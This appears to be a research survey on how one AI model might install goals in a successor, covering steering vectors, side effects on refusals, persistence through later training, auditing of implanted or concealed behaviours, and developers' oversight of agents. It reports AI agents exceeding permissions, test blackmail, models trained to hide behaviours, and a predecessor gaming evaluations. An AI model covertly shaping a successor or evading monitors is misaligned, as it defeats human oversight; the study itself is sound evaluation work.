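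A predecessor training its successor to prefer summaries could add a vector for over-explaining during training, so that the successor picks up less of that habit from the examples. It should not add the vector for summaries, because the successor would then learn less of the preference.

The method works less cleanly in practice. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that taught sycophancy or hallucination while applying preventative steering at strengths from 0 to 3. The table gives the results for hallucination.

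| Model | Hallucination score, strength 3 | Harmful requests answered, strength 0 | Harmful requests answered, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77% | 72% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95% | 61% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70% | 91% | 6% |

Without steering, the hallucination scores were above 96%, so steering blocked only part of the trait, and hardly any of it in Llama. It had a much larger effect on refusals, which it wasn't meant to change. This side effect was helpful and may largely have offset damage from the training data. But steering against sycophancy raised Llama's rate of answering harmful requests from 8.2% to 11.9%, although another safety test showed a small improvement. General knowledge scores varied by no more than 2.1 points in any series, so testing ability alone would have missed these effects. Each figure comes from a single run.

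### Why steering fails on some inputs

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis posted publicly in 2026, examines why steering vectors work for some behaviours and fail for others. Braun made vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat, an older model, from 250 pairs of examples each, and tested them on 500 new questions. Each question had two possible answers, only one of which matched the behaviour, and he measured how far steering moved the model's preference towards that answer.

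The steering vectors worked on average, but they moved the model in the wrong direction on about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% for the most reliably steered behaviour to 50% for the least.

Averaging is part of the explanation. Each pair of examples gives a difference in activations, and v is the average of these differences. If two pairs give (3, 1) and (3, −1), the average is (3, 0), which resembles both. If they give (3, 1) and (−3, 1), the average is (0, 1), and most of each difference has cancelled out. Braun found that vectors worked better when the individual differences pointed in similar directions, and also when activations with and without the behaviour formed two well-separated groups along v.

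A predecessor can check for cancellation before it steers anything:

ratio = average length of the individual differences / length of v

The ratio is 1 if all the differences are identical and grows as they become less alike. In the example it is 1.05 for the first two pairs and 3.16 for the second two. Braun's most steerable behaviours had ratios near 2, and the least steerable had ratios above 4. If the differences all have the same length, their average cosine similarity to v (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) is one divided by the ratio. By that measure, even the vectors for the most steerable behaviours matched individual examples only loosely, with an average similarity of about 0.5.

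Braun compared seven kinds of prompt for making the vectors, including some with explicit instructions or worked examples. None solved the problem or was consistently best, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one kind tended to be hard with the others. This suggests that the difficulty lies in how the model represents the behaviour. However, the tests covered only one model choosing between two short answers, and steering a preference about whole documents could give different results.

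### How steering compares with other methods

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) rates steering, fine-tuning, adapters and prompting on eight criteria, including reliability, specificity, efficiency and reversibility. It rates steering vectors made from average differences in activations as reliable, but the evidence on how well they generalise to new settings is mixed. It considers steering specific, efficient and easy to reverse, but weaker on global guarantees.

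The favourable rating for reliability seems to conflict with Braun's results. Ostermann and colleagues based their ratings on published work, not new experiments, and call them indicative. A method can also receive a good rating for its average effect while failing on many individual inputs.

Their advice on choosing a method is more useful for a predecessor. They recommend changing the weights when a change should be global, persistent and general, and steering when it should be temporary or depend on context. Giving a successor a goal is normally a change of the first kind. They count steering's reversibility as an advantage, but it is a weakness if the goal is supposed to last.

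### Side effects on other behaviours

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of side effects. The researchers defined 67 behaviours, such as concision, thoroughness and admitting uncertainty, and made a vector for each in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. In each model, between 47 and 52 of the vectors reliably changed the behaviour they were made for. For those vectors, the researchers found the range of strengths that still gave normal text, then sampled answers to 96 prompts at five strengths within that range. A judge model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on each of the 67 behaviours.

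Steering one behaviour significantly changed another in 33% to 50% of the pairs, or about 22 to 33 side effects per vector. A typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random vectors moved the scores by only about 0.007, so general disruption of the model doesn't explain the side effects.

One pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, accounted for about 64% of the variation. A vector for closing summaries could easily overlap with this pattern and make the successor wordier or more abrupt throughout a document. Evaluators should therefore measure the length and detail of the main text as well as the summary.

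Comparing steering vectors predicts these effects poorly, because many of the effects are asymmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had opposite signs. Any measure of similarity is the same in both directions, so for these pairs it must predict the wrong sign in one direction. The best such measure explained at most 23% of the variation.

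Ong and colleagues' own forecast uses only ordinary, unsteered text. They fit a matrix P that predicts the activations at a later layer from those at the steered layer, and a probe rⱼ that recognises behaviour j at the later layer. The predicted effect of vector vᵢ on behaviour j is

rⱼ · (P vᵢ)

For the largest tenth of the predicted effects, the forecast had the right sign 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. It was worse at predicting which effects would be large. A predecessor or evaluator could use the forecast to decide what to test first, but would still need to run the tests. The scores also warrant some caution because human ratings confirmed the judge model's ordering for only 4 of 15 headline behaviours.

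Safety behaviour needs a separate check, because steering a model towards a trait not explicitly tied to refusal can still change how often it answers harmful requests. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models towards such traits and tested them on 100 harmful requests. On the requests alone, the rate of harmful answers typically changed by less than 15 percentage points. When the prompts also tried to get past the model's refusals, the rate rose by as much as 57 points for some traits and fell by as much as 50 for others.

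The researchers attribute this to overlap between the steering vectors and the direction in the activations that controls refusal. The overlap explained at least 85% of the variation in five of the six models, and removing the overlapping part of a vector reduced its effect. But Ong and colleagues found that similarity to the refusal direction did not predict the effect on refusals in their three models. They used milder prompts, which may explain some of the disagreement. While the disagreement remains unresolved, low overlap doesn't prove that a vector is safe, so evaluators should measure refusals directly.

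Steering can also reproduce something like emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow training. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of each model on insecure code. They averaged the difference between the copy's activations and the original's on the same coding requests, then added this average difference to the original's activations at a = 3. The table shows the share of coherent, harmful answers on one of their two tests.

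| Model | Original | Fine-tuned copy | Original with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma3-12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% |

Steering had a larger effect than the training that produced the vector, probably because a = 3 triples the average shift. Vectors from training on secure code caused no comparable rise. Both tests consist of harmful requests, so they mainly measure whether a model stops refusing. Betley and colleagues originally found misaligned answers to ordinary questions, which is a broader change in character.

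### Can a fixed vector carry a goal?

A successor that prefers closing summaries should add one to a long report, leave a two-line message alone and restore a summary that an editor has deleted. These situations call for different actions, but a fixed steering vector adds the same numbers to the activations in all of them.

The results can still differ, because later layers combine the vector with everything else in the activations. Suppose a later unit that promotes writing a summary outputs max(0, s + e − 1), where s is the pull towards a summary, and e is 1 at the end of a long document and 0 everywhere else.

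| Position in the text | Output without steering (s = 0) | Output with steering (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Middle of a document (e = 0) | 0 | 0 |
| End of a long document (e = 1) | 0 | 1 |

The same vector now produces a summary only where one belongs. This works only if the successor already has a unit that combines the two conditions, because the vector can't create one.

The best evidence that this happens in real models comes from "function vectors", which Ostermann and colleagues discuss. Todd and colleagues found vectors in a model's attention heads that encode a task, or a rule linking inputs to outputs. Adding such a vector in an unrelated context reliably made the model perform the task, so one vector led to different outputs for different inputs. As further evidence, Cao and colleagues found that a single vector from coding data increased harmful answers in all 16 categories of request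 they tested, and that the answers fitted the requests.

Braun's results are the best evidence against the view that one direction can represent any behaviour, because a third of the questions moved the wrong way. He concludes that a constant shift is often too inflexible to produce the change needed in the model. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) makes a similar point about reducing bias, which is that adding the same vector to every input can correct some too much and others too little.

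The steering vectors tested so far also provide little evidence about steering a model's goals. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, made persona vectors for 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Both models already showed all nine traits related to working as an agent, including being goal-oriented, and steering raised those scores by only 2 to 4 points out of 100 on average. Steering worked best on stylistic traits and faults such as hyperbole and sycophancy. Making a model more goal-oriented would not determine which goal it pursues.

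A fixed vector can probably switch on a goal that the successor already knows how to apply, but it's unlikely to teach a new condition or a new trade-off. For example, a vector may be able to produce a preference for summaries, because a capable model can already tell a report from a short message. Getting the successor to decide what to cut so that the summary still fits when space is short is harder.

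If a fixed vector fails, a rank-1 adapter is the natural next step. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), a study of image generators, describes such an adapter as a steering vector whose strength depends on the input. The adapter adds a fixed direction multiplied by a number it calculates from each activation, so it can have a strong effect at the end of a report and almost none in a short message. Evaluators could train a fixed vector and an adapter on the same examples, adjust them until both add summaries to reports equally often, and then compare how often each adds a summary to a text that doesn't need one.

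## Measuring how precisely the goal was installed

A predecessor that installs a goal precisely gives its successor that goal and changes nothing else. Evaluators can't confirm this from a single score for the target goal. A successor that adds a plain-language summary to 80% of its reports may have the intended preference, or may have learned to make every document longer. Evaluators can break precision into five measurements.

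| Measurement | Good result for closing summaries | Poor result |
|---|---|---|
| New situations | The successor restores a summary that an editor deleted | It adds summaries only to texts like the training examples |
| Side effects | Its other preferences and its abilities stay the same | It also writes longer reports and refuses more requests |
| Challenge and cost | It keeps the preference when a user questions it or space is short | It drops the preference at the first objection |
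| Persistence | It still adds summaries after later training on other tasks | The preference disappears |
| Identification | An examiner who doesn't know the goal can describe it | The examiner finds nothing, or only "likes structure" |

The five scores should stay separate, because an average could hide a serious failure. For example, a predecessor might make a preference very persistent by changing the successor's whole writing style.

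### The grid test

In a grid test, several predecessors each install a different harmless goal in a fresh copy of the same successor, and evaluators score every successor on every goal. The researchers who trained copies of Olmo on nine rules used such a grid, testing each copy on all nine. In the invented example below, which has three goals, each number is the percentage of documents that show the preference.

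| Goal the predecessor installed | Closing summaries | Tables | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untouched successor) | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Closing summaries | **80** | 25 | 30 |
| Tables | 35 | **70** | 20 |
| Worked examples | 35 | 15 | **60** |

Let S(i, j) be the score on goal j of the successor that received goal i, and let U(j) be the untouched successor's score. Then

target gain(i) = S(i, i) − average of S(k, i) over the other trained successors k

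side effect(i, j) = S(i, j) − U(j), for every goal j other than i

Summaries rose by 60 points, from 20% to 80%, in the successor trained to prefer them. But they also rose to 35% in the other two successors, whose predecessors had no preference for summaries. The target gain is therefore 80 − 35 = 45 points. The remaining 15 points probably come from something all the training runs shared, such as carefully formatted examples.

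| Installed goal | Total change in that goal | Target gain | Average size of side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing summaries | +60 | 45 | 7.5 |
| Tables | +60 | 50 | 12.5 |
| Worked examples | +30 | 35 | 10 |

The last column ignores plus and minus signs because a rise of 15 points and a fall of 10 would otherwise partly cancel. The total changes for summaries and tables are equal, but the predecessor that installed tables had both a larger target gain and larger side effects. For worked examples, the target gain is larger than the total change because training for tables made worked examples less common.

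Some of the smaller effects could be chance. If each percentage comes from 100 documents, the fall in worked examples from 30% to 20% has a 95% margin of error of about 12 points either way. With 400 documents, the margin is about 6 points. Repeated training runs are necessary too. A larger grid produces more false alarms. Ten goals give 90 possible side effects, and a test with a 5% error rate would flag about four or five even if none were real.

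A grid can detect side effects only on the goals in its columns. A single steering vector typically caused more than 20 side effects in Ong and colleagues' experiments, so three columns would miss many of them. Evaluators should add columns for goals that no predecessor installed, and for general knowledge, instruction following and refusals. They should also avoid goals that overlap. If one column measured closing summaries and another measured opening abstracts, a successor that had correctly learned to help busy readers would appear to have a side effect.

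### New situations, challenge and cost

Tests of implanted facts are a starting point for measuring how well a goal generalises and withstands challenge. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) adapted the belief-depth tests used by Slocum and colleagues. One of their false facts was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. They asked models to plan a trip to Canada's capital that took account of the climate and altitude, which requires using the fact without repeating it. In a separate test, they challenged the model twice, the second time saying that authoritative references contradicted the fact. The model passed only if it asserted the fact both before and after the challenges.

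Evaluators need to challenge a preference slightly differently. If a user tells the successor to leave out the summary, it should probably do so, because a preference for summaries needn't override instructions. A better test is whether it adds a summary to the next document, where no such instruction applies. Evaluators can also argue that summaries waste space and see whether the successor stops adding them. They need to write down the right response to each challenge beforehand, or they could count both obedience and persistence as success.

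Sutradhar and Roger's tests do not measure whether a model holds to a belief when doing so means giving something up. Ji's experiment on promises comes closer, because it measured how many more people a workshop had to help before a model would break its promise. With summaries, the tradeoff could be space. Evaluators would set a strict word limit, vary the share of it that a summary would take up, and find the share at which the successor includes a summary in half its documents.

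Suppose two successors both add summaries to 90% of documents when there is no word limit. Under a limit, one still adds them to half its documents when a summary takes up 20% of the space, while the other drops to half when a summary takes up only 5%. A test without a word limit would rate them equally, but the first gives the preference much more weight. The preference can also be too strong, as when a successor cuts a safety warning to fit a summary. The written goal should therefore state roughly how much weight the preference should have.

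### Persistence through later training

Developers usually train a model further after any one change, so evaluators need to know how much of the goal remains. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, used a measure that also suits goals:

persistence = (both − later only) / (first only − later only)

"First only" is the score of a model that received only the first training, "later only" that of a model that received only the later training, and "both" that of a model that received the first and then the later. If 80% of documents have summaries after the goal is installed, 30% after the later training alone and 70% after both, persistence is (70 − 30)/(80 − 30), or 0.8. A value of 0 means the successor ended up no different from one that never received the goal.

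The comparison with "later only" matters because later training can change the target behaviour by itself. For example, reinforcement learning shortened the answers of Glass and colleagues' unedited models.

Plaut trained four open-weight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on tasks with simulated tools, such as freeing disk space or updating a patient's medication. A safe agent would, for example, check which files matter before deleting any. When he trained the models for safety with DPO and then for helpfulness, an average of 84% of the safety gain remained (64% to 105% for individual models). When he trained for helpfulness first, only 4% to 11% of the helpfulness gain remained on average after safety training, depending on the training settings.

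The difference between the two orders shows that persistence depends on what the later training teaches. Plaut acknowledges that his helpfulness training may have been ineffective, which would make safety look durable. He avoided another weakness by scoring each trained model with a judge that had not supplied its training data.

The safety training persisted, but it wasn't precise. Across all training arrangements, models that gained more in safety lost more in helpfulness, and this relationship explained 77% of the variation. Training for safety and helpfulness at the same time didn't avoid the trade-off, although the data included agents that did well on both. In a grid test, the lost helpfulness would appear as a large side effect.

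*Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) reported much worse persistence. Compassion for animals was installed in a model through midtraining, then measured after later supervised fine-tuning. After fine-tuning for helpfulness, the model scored 1.12 standard deviations below the untrained base model on compassion. After fine-tuning on code, it did not differ significantly from the base model. The paper suggests that later training does more damage when it overlaps with the installed value, and that the value may be suppressed rather than destroyed. Evaluators should therefore try several kinds of later training. To test a preference for summaries, for example, they could train the model on coding, which is largely unrelated to the preference, and on writing brief answers, which works against it.

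### Alignment documents followed by reasoning training

The largest of these persistence experiments imitated how a developer trains a reasoning model. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported on three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. One copy was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, another on the same number about AIs that misbehave, and the third on neither set. All three then received supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training so it would not obscure the effect of the documents.

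| Test | Result after reasoning training |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions close to the documents | Aligned documents best, misaligned documents worst, with small differences |
| Seven tests in chat | Mostly similar scores for the two kinds of document, both at or above the copy without documents |
| Tests of the model as an agent | No significant difference on average |

The chat results show why a control with a different goal is useful. The aligned documents raised the scores, but so did documents about misbehaving AIs. If OpenAI had compared the aligned documents only with no documents, the higher scores would have looked like evidence that the installed values had persisted. The researchers suggest that both sets may have made alignment more prominent to the model, which then learned good behaviour more easily from reinforcement learning.

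Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic report a more encouraging result in *Teaching Claude Why*. They trained models on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. In one experiment, this reduced the rate of blackmail in a test from 65% to 19%. The improvements from such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning, and alignment continued to improve.

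The content of the documents may explain part of the disagreement. Kutasov and colleagues used detailed descriptions of a character and its principles, while OpenAI used stories and articles about AIs making particular choices. But the models, tests and later training also differed. Giving models trained on each set of documents the same later training would be a fairer comparison. Until someone does that, evaluators should not assume that documents explaining the reasons for a goal will make it last.

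Reinforcement learning can also install a lasting value. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) rewarded models for beneficial traits and then fine-tuned them on bad medical advice. These models lost less alignment than a control that had skipped the reinforcement learning. The control had also received less training overall, so the extra durability might come from reinforcement learning in general. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that values learned in an early stage can persist, grow stronger and make new ones harder to form. If that also holds for language models, a successor that already has a competing preference may be harder for its predecessor to change.

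### When a successor trains on its own answers

A goal can also drift when a successor trains on its own answers, filtered by a judge, as in the value dynamics project described earlier. In each round, a model with 4 or 7 billion parameters wrote six answers to every prompt, and the judge kept two for training. The project measured the model's taste for risky gambles by the share of its answers that chose the gamble.

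Two numbers predicted how far the selection would shift the value:

average of the kept answers − average of all answers ≈ spread × agreement

Spread is the standard deviation of the six answers' scores for the value. Agreement is the correlation between those scores and the judge's preferences. For example, if the answers average 0.60, with a spread of 0.20 and an agreement of 0.5, the kept answers should average about 0.60 + (0.20 × 0.5) = 0.70. After training, the model's own score moves close to 0.70. The formula needs no extra constant because picking the top two of six raises the average by about one standard deviation if the scores are normally distributed.

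The formula explained 80% of the variation in the shift across 367 rounds. The project also forecast where a run would end, using only measurements from the first round. On a scale from 0 to 1, the forecast was off by 0.118 on average, compared with 0.431 for a forecast of no change. Most of the remaining error came from changes in agreement during a run, so evaluators should remeasure agreement periodically.

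A judge can therefore weaken a preference for summaries without evaluating summaries. If it favours short answers, its agreement with the preference will be negative, and the successor will add fewer summaries after each round. The formula also implies that a successor that adds a summary to *every* document will not drift this way, because the judge has no documents without summaries to choose. In the project, adding answers from the original model restored the variety and let the judge change a value that had stopped changing. This was a single experiment with short runs, so the formula is better for choosing which successors to monitor than for deciding that a goal will last.

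### Can an outside examiner identify the goal?

An examiner who doesn't know the target goal can independently check what the predecessor installed. For example, if the goal was a preference for closing summaries and the examiner identifies that preference, the change is probably specific. The predecessor may have taught a general style instead if the examiner reports only that the successor "writes long, formal documents".

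The best results come from comparing the model before and after training. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran both versions of a model on 10,000 ordinary web texts and recorded their activations on the first five tokens. They subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences at each position. They used these averages in two ways, translating them into related words and adding amplified versions to the model's activations as it wrote. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the first method produced words such as "culinary". Under the second, the model was asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist and began writing about baking.

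The researchers gave this information about the activations to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also ask the models five questions. It identified the broad training objective for 91% of 33 test models. An agent that could ask 50 questions but had no information about the activations succeeded for only 39%. The standard was fairly low, since naming the general topic was enough for the models trained on false facts. The agent with information about the activations described the details well for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the other agent.

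Another approach has the changed model describe its own training. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, call their version Diff Interpretation Tuning. They fine-tuned thousands of copies of a model, each on a known subject, and trained one LoRA adapter that made any of the copies name its subject. They then added the adapter to 100 copies it had not trained on. In one experiment the subject was a topic that the copy mentioned only after a secret code, and in the other it was a news event. A judge scored the answers from 1 to 5, with these results for Qwen3-4B:

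| Adapter | Identifying hidden topics | Identifying news events |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Trained on news events | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| None | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Each adapter worked well on its own kind of training and was almost useless on the other. An adapter trained to report favourite topics might therefore miss a preference about how documents end. The adapters that Goel and colleagues trained to report the secret code got none of 100 codes right on any of the five models tested. An examiner may likewise find that a successor prefers summaries but miss the condition that limits the preference, such as a minimum length.

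*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used larger models and more varied training examples, which made the method generalise much better. One test used a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models. The adapter made the model reveal 16 of its 52 related behaviours, but the model never stated the aim that connected them. This matters for a test of goals, because an examiner might report that a successor adds summaries, defines terms and avoids jargon without recognising that its goal is to help lay readers. The adapter also led models that did not deliberately underperform to claim that they did in 15.8% of responses. Examiners should therefore receive some untouched successors too, without being told which they are.

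*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compares examiners' tools on a common set of 56 models. The researchers implanted one of 14 behaviours in each model, such as flattery or a hidden bias against AI regulation. They made four models for each behaviour by combining two ways of installing it with two ways of training the model not to admit to it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

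The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model. The best tool, in which a second model wrote many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that examined the model's activations did worse. This appears to conflict with Minder and colleagues' findings, but the AuditBench tools examined only the finished model, without comparing it with the version before training. Evaluators in a transmission test are better placed than an AuditBench agent because they have both versions.

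Shenoy and colleagues report that their adapter scores 59% on AuditBench, compared with 53% for the next best method. A more recent version of *AuditBench* reports 58.0% for its best tool, so the adapter's real lead may be very small.

The agent's success depended heavily on how the behaviour was installed. Averaged across the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents, and in 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against admitting the behaviour. If one predecessor uses documents and another uses examples, their identification scores will therefore reflect the method as much as the precision. Evaluators should compare successors that received their goals by the same method.

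The number of guesses also matters. AuditBench's agent had to describe the behaviour in its own words, so ten guesses were reasonable. But an examiner choosing from a list of the 14 behaviours would be right by chance 71% of the time with ten guesses, and 7% with one.

### Why results on test models may not carry over

Researchers build these models with something for the examiner to find, which may make them unusually easy to read. Minder and colleagues think the traces they found are partly due to overfitting. When every training example is about cakes, a model can predict the examples better by adding a little of that subject to everything it processes. Removing this constant part of the activations made the fine-tuned models worse on their training data, but it made two of the three models they tested better on ordinary text.

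The traces became much weaker when the researchers mixed unrelated text into the training data, and broad chat training left almost none. A real successor learns many things at once, so a goal that a predecessor adds throughout a long development may leave no readable trace. A short training job at the end more closely resembles the training of the test models. Minder and colleagues could still identify such a job by comparing the finished model with its base model, even though ordinary chat training had taken place in between.

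AuditBench has similar limits. Each model has one deliberately implanted behaviour, and the agent knows there is something to look for. Sheshadri and colleagues note that concerns that arise more diffusely may be harder to find, and that their main results come from one base model, Llama 3.3 70B. Tools that learn from test models can also memorise them. *WaXup* (2026), which trained models to describe their own behaviour, found its baseline version quickly memorised the 520 models it trained on. An examiner's success rate should therefore be measured on models built by other people with other methods.

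### When training targets the measure

All five measurements become less reliable if the predecessor can train against them. Sutradhar and Roger encountered this problem while trying to make one model believe any false fact placed between special tags in its prompt. Their method, prompt-conditioned document training, fine-tunes a model on documents about many false facts, with each document preceded by the fact it assumes. On simple questions, the original model acted on a new fact without mentioning the prompt as its source in 9% of answers, compared with 86% after training on 10,000 facts.

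The model sometimes still said it was relying on "the provided facts". Sutradhar and Roger therefore added reinforcement learning that rewarded it for acting on the fact and never mentioning the tag or prompt, even in its written reasoning. Scores rose further and matched those from ordinary document training on some tests. But the reward was almost the same as the measure of belief, so the model could have learned to stop mentioning the prompt without believing the fact any more than before. They say this makes their belief tests harder to trust.

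They also looked for words such as "false" and "wrong" in the model's activations and found no sign that it internally rejected the facts. This evidence is useful because the reward did not directly depend on it, but it isn't conclusive, since a model could represent doubt in a way this method misses.

Kutasov and colleagues found a similar problem in safety training. They trained Claude on scenarios resembling their tests, in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means. Claude then misbehaved less often on the tests but did no better in separate automated audits. Training on 3 million tokens of data in which Claude advised *users* who faced ethical dilemmas improved the test results as much as training on about 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. It also improved the audit results.

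Evaluators should hide some entire measurements from the predecessor, along with the final questions. For example, the predecessor could see how often its successor adds summaries to reports, but not the tests of what the successor will give up to add them or whether the habit lasts, nor the examiner's descriptions. If the practice score rises over several attempts while the hidden scores stay the same, the predecessor is probably improving the successor's test performance without making it hold the goal more firmly.

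## Deciding whether to grant the access

AI companies already support research that lets AI models change the weights of small open models. It is less clear whether they allow this for models they plan to release. Anthropic and OpenAI have published a good deal about how much work their agents do, but little about what those agents are allowed to do to a successor's weights.

### Small open models

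In Chen and colleagues' study of automated researchers, people set the rules in advance and an AI monitor approved each method. The monitor, which ran on the same model as the research agents (Claude Opus 4.8), read the code before training could start, and any later change to the code needed a new approval. The system also locked each agent's written description of its method before the agent saw any results, so it could not make up a different justification afterwards.

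The same arrangement would work for a test of goal transmission. Even if an agent calculated the edit by formula, people would have a written description and a script they could read and rerun.

Anyone can download models of this size, so a research group can repeat such work without a developer's permission. The group still has to isolate the agents and keep the trained copies out of use.

### Copies of a production model

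In the closest published case, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. Chen and colleagues limited Sonnet to data because of cost and speed, so the trial doesn't show that Anthropic considers stronger access too dangerous. They don't say in the main text who at Anthropic approved the trial. They plan more work on production-grade models.

A team can fine-tune some production models without holding their weights. In the persona experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, whose weights OpenAI does not release. An agent working through a commercial fine-tuning service would control the data and a few settings, but couldn't edit the weights directly.

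Developers have begun to give outside evaluators access to unreleased models too. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November 2026, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by the newsletter writer thezvi. The evaluators can receive checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on the evaluation. thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own staff, according to *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* by Ghaffary. These arrangements let people examine models and do not authorise AI agents to change them. But an evaluator with the checkpoints from before and after a transmission test could check its result independently.

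### The successor that a developer will release

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, explains that "leads" means the AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At the next level, full autonomy, an AI would find a problem, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude had not reached that level in any of the work Anthropic measured.

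The 26% measures how much of the work Claude does, not what it has permission to do. To calculate it, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude studied how staff and agents carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. A task that Claude leads could be a small experiment or a change to the next production model, and the total doesn't separate the two.

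An agent can be supervised without a person seeing every action. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at a time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. In a month with more than a billion of these decisions, that is at least 21,000 blocked actions. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and passed about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, to people. Staff also supervise the agents they start, so these figures don't cover all human oversight.

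OpenAI gives a clearer account of which decisions people keep. *Research acceleration* (2026) states that OpenAI's staff still choose what to research and which findings to follow up, and still decide on scaling up, pausing and releasing systems. Agents now do 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labour in the company's research organisation, and they increasingly monitor training runs. The document gives no rule on whether an agent may start a training run itself.

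| Model | Write data | Start training jobs | Change weights directly | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models in Chen and colleagues' study | Yes, but not the agents' own answers | Yes | Yes | An AI monitor, under rules that people set |
| Early copy of Claude Opus 4.8 | Yes | Only with a fixed method | No | Not stated |
| Anthropic's next release | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
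| OpenAI's next release | Not stated as a general rule | Not stated | Not stated | People decide whether to scale, pause or deploy |

"Not stated" refers only to the studies, posts and press reports discussed above. A company's scaling policy or system cards may contain a narrower rule, and other developers may have their own rules, so anyone planning a test should check those too.

Weight access and ordinary coding help also overlap more than the table shows. If an agent writes the training code and an employee starts the run after a quick look, the agent has shaped the successor's weights without formal permission to change them. Limiting who may start a run therefore protects the successor only if that person understands what the run will do.

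### Who can stop a training run

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed stricter approval for its largest training runs. Its proposal, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company's long-term aim is a "safety case", a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk like those that other safety-critical industries use.

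Under OpenAI's proposed principles for frontier training safety, several senior managers would review the documentation, and each could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* lists reviewers including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers responsible for a run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. OpenAI has begun to put these proposals into practice.

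The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. They would not cover a predecessor that fine-tuned its successor on documents or edited its weights by formula, because both the method and the stage would be different. Under OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the successor would still need a safety review to advance from research to internal deployment, and another to advance to external deployment.

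OpenAI's older rules depend mainly on what a model can do. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes AI self-improvement among the capabilities the company tracks. A model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The model's capabilities trigger this process, so an agent's request for weight access doesn't trigger it by itself.

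OpenAI tightened these arrangements in response to several incidents in 2026 in which agents exceeded their permissions. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, stronger isolation and wider monitoring. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools, for models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. After another incident in September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It has also built a central control that can, within 35 seconds, stop a research workload from producing further output.

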